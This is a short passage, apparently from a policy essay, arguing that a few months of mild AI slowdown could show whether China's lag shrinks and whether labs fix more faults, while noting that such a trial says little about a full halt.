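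Pacing can also produce some of the missing evidence. During a few months of mild slowdown, a government could watch whether China's lag shrank and whether its own laboratories found and fixed more faults, then extend or end the slowdown. This trial would reveal little about how quickly a rival would catch up during a complete halt, since the rival would still have new American work to copy. If the lag is hard to measure to within a few months, a short trial might also end before anyone could tell whether the lag had changed.
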